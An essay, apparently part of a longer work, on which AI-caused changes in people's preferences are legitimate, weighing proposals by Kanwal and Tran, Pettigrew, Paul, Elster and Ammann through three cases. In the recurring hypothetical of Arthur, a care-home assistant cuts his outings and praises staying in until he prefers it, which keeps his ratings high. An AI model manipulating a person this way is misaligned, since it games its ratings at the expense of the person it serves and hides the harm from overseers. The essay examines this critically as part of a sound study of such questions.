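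The Model Spec's rule depends on whose agenda the AI is following. If a company instructs its sales assistant to recommend the company's own products, the assistant is following the company's agenda and may present a selection of true facts, much as the prosecutor does. A customer who knows she is talking to the company's assistant can allow for this, as the judge allows for the design of the test, but a customer who thinks she is getting neutral advice can't, like the judge who was wrong about how the test worked.

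## Which changes in preference are legitimate

Someone with a net can establish that the photographs misled Mara, but nobody can establish in the same way that she was wrong to start liking dead ponds. The rules in *Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal for limiting how an AI may change people, reflect this difference. For beliefs, Kanwal and Tran can aim at the truth. Each factual belief that feeds into a person's preferences must, on average, be no further from the evidence after an interaction than before it:

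expected error at step t + 1 ≤ error at step t

They apply this rule only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. Their rules for preferences limit how far a person's preferences move, how much they conflict, and how much the person later regrets, but don't specify what anyone ought to want.

People still judge changes in preference all the time, as three cases show. Ines finds Bartók's string quartets ugly. Her music assistant plays her a little each week and explains what to listen for, and by spring she loves them. An assistant helps Karim, a heavy drinker, to stop, and eventually he no longer wants to drink. Arthur lives in a care home where an assistant arranges his outings, and he rates the assistant every month. Outings are hard to arrange, so over two years the assistant cuts them from eight a month to one, while praising quiet afternoons. By the end he prefers to stay in, and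 his ratings are as high as ever.

No assistant lied, and all three people know the facts. Most people would welcome the changes in Ines and Karim and object to the change in Arthur. A good standard should explain this difference or give a reason to reconsider it.

### Whether some things are worth wanting

Realists about value think that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. He has made no factual error, yet he seems to be making some kind of mistake. If he is, preferences can be wrong much as beliefs can, even though we have no instrument for checking them.

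A realist can say that company is worth wanting and heavy drinking isn't, so Arthur's change was for the worse and Karim's for the better. On the same view, Ines has gained if Bartók's music is as good as its admirers think. These are the expected answers, but few disagreements about how to live are as one-sided as the Tuesday case. Some thoughtful people, for example, prefer solitude to company.

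Realists also judge a change in preference by its result, regardless of how it came about. If the assistant had hypnotised Ines into loving Bartók, her new taste would be just as good by their standard. Realists can add that control over one's own tastes is itself worth wanting, but they would then need to explain what control means, which people who reject realism are also trying to do.

### Approval before and after the change

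The simplest way to avoid ranking ways of life is to ask the person beforehand whether they want the change. Arthur would have refused to lose his outings, which is the right answer. But Ines would have said she didn't want to like Bartók, and Karim might have refused help on all but his worst mornings. A rule that requires the earlier self's approval would block all three changes, and it has the same fault as reward lock-in.

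All three approve after the change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed this kind of approval as a test for nudges. A nudge passes if people would judge afterwards that it left them better off, if they had time, the relevant evidence and no biases. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that the test needs a theory of which ways of thinking are biases. For instance, whether to nudge someone into paying £200 a month into a pension instead of £140 depends on whether it is irrational for them to care much less about their retired self. The idealised conditions change nothing for Arthur, since he has no false belief to correct.

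When a manipulator changes what someone wants, any later approval comes from the person as changed by the manipulation. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when he learns of the methods he is glad the government used them.

Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

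Requiring a person to approve of a change both before and after it happens rules out the government's campaign and Arthur's change. It would also rule out Ines's change, unless she was already curious about Bartók, and Karim's if he didn't want to stop. The requirement can also allow too much. Pettigrew describes a man who values a future as a parent at 128 and a childless one at 120. If he becomes a parent, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, so he meets the requirement, but the change leaves him with a life he values very little.

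A gradual change can also pass the test if someone applies it to each step separately. The assistant cuts Arthur's outings seven times in two years. He may hardly mind losing one outing, and a few months later he doesn't miss it. All seven cuts could pass, but the whole change could still fail if someone compared the last month with the first. The test therefore needs a record of what Arthur wanted before the assistant arrived.

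### What the earlier self cannot know

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt the earlier self's verdict even when nobody has interfered with it. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and also changes what they care about. Her examples include becoming a parent. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out the standard rule that her argument challenges, in which the value of an act A is

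V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(A and S), summed over the possible states S

The rule requires a utility for every outcome. Ines can't supply one for loving Bartók, because she can't know from a description what the quartets will sound like once she has learned to follow them. Any decision to consent or refuse would therefore be uninformed.

One reply is that she can learn from other people. Suppose that seven in ten listeners who persevered would rate the result 90 and the rest would rate it 20, and that her present listening is worth 50. The expected value of trying is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, so she should try. This is reasonable for Ines, but other people's testimony has the same weakness as later approval. If the assistant had taught every resident of Arthur's home to prefer quiet afternoons, they would all recommend quiet afternoons to a newcomer.

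Paul suggests that a person can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That would be a good reason for Ines to say yes, but it wouldn't have been a reason for Arthur, who already knew what a quiet afternoon was like and didn't want thirty a month. Karim may also know both lives, if he remembers being sober. Paul's argument therefore weakens the earlier self's veto mainly for new experiences.

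### Preferences that adapt to what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster writes about people who stop wanting what they can't have. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, which is a false belief. A fox that stopped wanting grapes would instead have an *adaptive preference*. Elster used such cases against the view that a society does well if it satisfies its members' wants. If people have stopped wanting what they can't get, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the society serves them well.

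Arthur's ratings are poor evidence for the same reason, and his case is worse than the fox's because the same assistant controls how many outings he gets, encourages him to want fewer, and benefits when he does. This is the closest human parallel to an AI that gets better ratings by making people easier to satisfy.

Psychologists have found a milder form of the effect in ordinary choices. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. Later work found that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An AI that chooses for people where they have no firm views might therefore change their tastes with little effort.

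Elster contrasts adaptation with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately trains their own wants. A Stoic and a defeated person may end up wanting equally little, but the Stoic chose to. If Arthur's legs were failing and he taught himself to enjoy staying in, few people would object. Wanting less can be the best response to a loss nobody can prevent. An assistant that only helped him accept such a loss would be doing him a service, but Arthur's assistant caused his loss and could have arranged the outings.

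Elster's distinction suggests that an adaptive preference should tend to reverse when the option returns, while a learned taste should last. To test Arthur's preference, the home could offer him eight outings a month again and say nothing in favour of staying in. If he soon wants them all, his contentment was probably resignation. Ines would presumably still love Bartók if her assistant went back to playing pop songs. But Arthur might stay in out of habit even if his contentment began as resignation. And if a recovered drinker starts drinking again when whisky is free, that doesn't show that his sobriety was only resignation.

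### Preferences about one's own preferences

A person can also have views about what they want to want, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call *meta-preferences* in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. For example, someone with sexist or racist instincts might wish to be rid of them. The paper calls views about how one's preferences should form *preference-change preferences*. For instance, a person might be happy to become more generous, but not through subliminal messages.

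Together these handle the three cases well. Karim may want a drink but also want to stop wanting one, and he may welcome an assistant that reminds him of his reasons. Ines may wish she could hear what her friends hear in Bartók. Arthur did not want to become less sociable, and he probably would not have agreed to a method that rationed his outings and praised what remained.

People's views about how their preferences may be changed also solve part of Paul's problem. Ines can't judge in advance what loving Bartók is worth, but she can agree to let her assistant introduce her to unfamiliar music as long as it tells her when it is trying to change her taste. She can then approve beforehand how her tastes may change without having to approve the result.

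But meta-preferences can change too. Pettigrew notes that someone who becomes a parent will probably also come to prefer having a parent's preferences. Arthur might likewise become proud of how little he asks for, so an observer would need to know what he thought at the start. It also isn't obvious that a meta-preference should win when it conflicts with an ordinary one. A gay man brought up to be ashamed of his desires may strongly want to lose them, and an AI that helped him try would harm him. Franklin and colleagues say only that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which doesn't settle his case, because his meta-preference is strong.

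They also point out that the usual picture of an ideal judge as calm, informed and unhurried depends on a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people instead think their truest preferences come out in moments of strong emotion.

Franklin and colleagues cite a narrower proposal by the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influences because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. On this view, learning and character planning are acceptable, but manipulation and addiction that someone else induces are not. The view explains what went wrong for Arthur if he didn't see the connection between the cuts and the praise. Taken strictly, though, it would also condemn much of an ordinary upbringing, since few people can explain why they like the food they grew up with.

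### A sound process of change

Nora Ammann argues in the post sequence *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She holds that legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good. One of her characters suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the change and could have stopped at any time. Ammann proposes these two features as a starting point for a fuller account of legitimacy.

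By this standard, Ines's case is largely legitimate. The assistant chose the music, so she directed the change less than Ammann's concert-goer did, but she could have turned it off in any week. Ammann sees both legitimate and illegitimate features in the case of someone whose recommender system leads them to jazz, partly because the company's interests shape what the system shows.

Karim's case is harder. Suppose he asks a clinic to keep him for two weeks even if he begs to leave. He has given up the ability to stop, which may be why the treatment works. Pettigrew discusses a smaller version, an app that logs him off social media after five minutes. If each self at each time has its own claim to autonomy, the app reduces the later self's autonomy, but if the claim belongs to the whole person, Pettigrew has made a plan that he will largely endorse. Ammann's standard can allow the clinic if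 Karim's choice to enter counts as directing the change, but then it needs a rule for how long an earlier choice can bind him.

Arthur's case shows that being able to stop isn't enough. He could have asked for more outings at any time, but the assistant had weakened his desire for them. The standard would work better if it also required him to know that his wishes were changing. An assistant could tell him every few months that he used to ask for eight outings and now asks for one, and invite him to talk to his daughter about it.

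### Counting every self

Pettigrew would let the person's selves at different times share the decision, an idea he developed in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. The self who faces a choice decides on behalf of all of them, much as the head of an organisation decides for its members.

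A person choosing between possible lives takes a weighted average of the scores each life gets from the selves who would live it. Every self normally gets some weight, but one whose values the person finds morally abhorrent can get none. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more weight, and people may give less to a future self they don't recognise as themselves. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if the average favours it both before the nudge and afterwards, when the person may weight the selves differently.

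The table gives illustrative scores for Ines, Karim and Arthur. As in Pettigrew's example, the present self gets three quarters of the weight. The present self is the earlier self before the change and the later self after it.

| Possible life | Earlier self's score | Later self's score | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines comes to love Bartók | 40 | 90 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Ines keeps her old taste | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
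| Karim recovers | 30 | 90 | 45 | 75 |
| Karim goes on drinking | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Arthur learns to want less | 20 | 70 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| Arthur keeps his outings | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The changes in Ines's and Karim's preferences pass. Arthur's fails because he would have been happier at every stage if he had kept his outings. If the outings had become impossible, his alternative would have been to stay in and resent it, with a score of 20 throughout, so learning to enjoy staying in would pass, as it should.

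The method also rejects the case of the parent who comes to value his life at 12, because before the choice, parenthood has an expected value of 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying childless.

But a later self who is enthusiastic enough can outweigh the earlier one. If the assistant made Arthur score his quiet life above 260, the change would pass. Pettigrew's own example has the same problem. A man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. Pettigrew says it seems wrong for a government to nudge this man into adopting. Yet his method gives parenthood an average of 38 and childlessness 12, so he concludes that the nudge would be legitimate. The nudge would be illegitimate only if the man gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight.

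One could defend this result by saying that the man's future happiness matters and that his first reaction neglected it. This is plausible for a parent, but an AI can directly influence how enthusiastic the later self is. We could avoid this by giving no weight to selves that an AI created by manipulation, but we would then need a separate account of manipulation. Pettigrew also concedes that many people have never set any weights. An AI that could change Arthur's tastes could probably also persuade him to care more about his future self.

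### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how a person's preferences develop over time instead of satisfying whatever the person wants at a given moment. Their limits on inner conflict and later regret would not protect Arthur, who is at peace with his quiet life, but two of their other limits bear on his case.

*Bounded influence* compares a person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline. Write Δ(t) for the gap at time *t*. The limits are

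Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*, and the sum of all the Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ and B are tolerances that the designers choose. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each moment, however slowly it opened. The budget B also counts a lasting change again at every step. If Ines's liking for Bartók stays 8 points above the baseline, it uses 8 points of the budget every month, and a budget of 100 runs out in just over a year even though her taste has stopped changing. Designers could repair both formulas, for example by capping the change from one month to the next.

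A more basic problem is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is welcome. Suppose that Ines's liking for Bartók rises from 1 to 9 out of 10, while Karim's liking for drink and Arthur's liking for outings fall from 9 to 1. If all three would have stayed the same without an AI, any limit on the size of the change that stops Arthur's also stops the other two. Distinguishing the cases requires a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be what a human tutor would achieve. Compared with a good music teacher, Ines's assistant has done nothing unusual, while Arthur's has moved him far from where an attentive carer would have left him. But choosing the teacher and the carer as baselines already requires judging which influences are good. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, discrimination and violence,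 where the person's existing path is part of the harm.

Their other relevant limit is *empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain an AI is about what a person wants, the more it should preserve the person's ability to shape their own future. This fits the three cases better. Ines can now enjoy more kinds of music and Karim has choices that drinking had closed off, while Arthur's life has narrowed. But some of the changes people value most, such as having children or taking religious vows, also close off options. An AI that always kept people's options open would discourage these commitments. The rule is therefore most useful when an AI would narrow someone's life without being asked to.

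### Which moral changes an AI should follow

Changes in moral views raise the same question, with more at stake for other people. Keswani and colleagues studied people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. They ask whether an AI should follow the earlier view, the later one, a mixture or neither when those choices change. They argue that it should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention.

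Their data show how hard it is to tell these apart. Some participants came to consider fewer features of the patients over time. This happened mainly among the 196 who answered the repeated questions most consistently, so random answering is unlikely to explain it. They might have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, fuller judgments. Or making the choices might have helped them discover what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

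The available training methods don't resolve this. Some give more weight to a person's latest choices, which suits real changes of mind, while others smooth out variation as noise, which suits lapses of attention. Developers have to know which kind of change they are facing before they can pick a method. Choices alone don't show this, so Keswani and colleagues suggest also asking people for their reasons and for their views on what the AI should aim at. Reasons would help with a participant who says she stopped counting alcohol use because she came to think it was unfair, but less with Arthur, who could sincerely describe the pleasures of quiet.

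### Whose standard it is

All these proposals face the obvious objection that they impose somebody's values. Ammann's standard favors self-direction, which some religious and family traditions rank below obedience or duty. Pettigrew lets people disregard selves they find abhorrent, and Kanwal and Tran's limits depend on tolerances that designers choose. Kanwal and Tran accept the objection, saying that their limits are not uniquely correct but that writing them down at least lets others scrutinize the choices.

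The usual reply is that freezing preferences imposes values too. An assistant that preserved the wishes Karim had when he installed it would favor the drinker he was then over the person he might become. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how readily they speak up for themselves. An AI that preserved those wants would preserve some of the effects of the inequality. Ammann adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable. An assistant that only suggests hobbies to fit someone's present tastes makes changing their mind harder.

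The reply defeats the claim that freezing preferences is neutral, but it doesn't justify developers in steering them. A parent or music teacher who shapes someone's tastes is one influence among many, whereas a single company's choice of standard could affect millions of people in the same direction. It also matters whether someone can correct a mistake. If an assistant wrongly declines to encourage Ines's interest in Bartók, a friend can still take her to a concert. If it wrongly teaches Arthur to want less, he is unlikely to complain, and the developers will see his ratings and conclude that nothing is wrong.

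People could set some of the limits themselves. Ines could allow her assistant to broaden her taste in music but not change her politics, and Arthur could have asked the home to tell his daughter if his outings fell by half. Such instructions would still give the earlier self some power over the later one. Many people would never write any, and the developer's default would apply to them.
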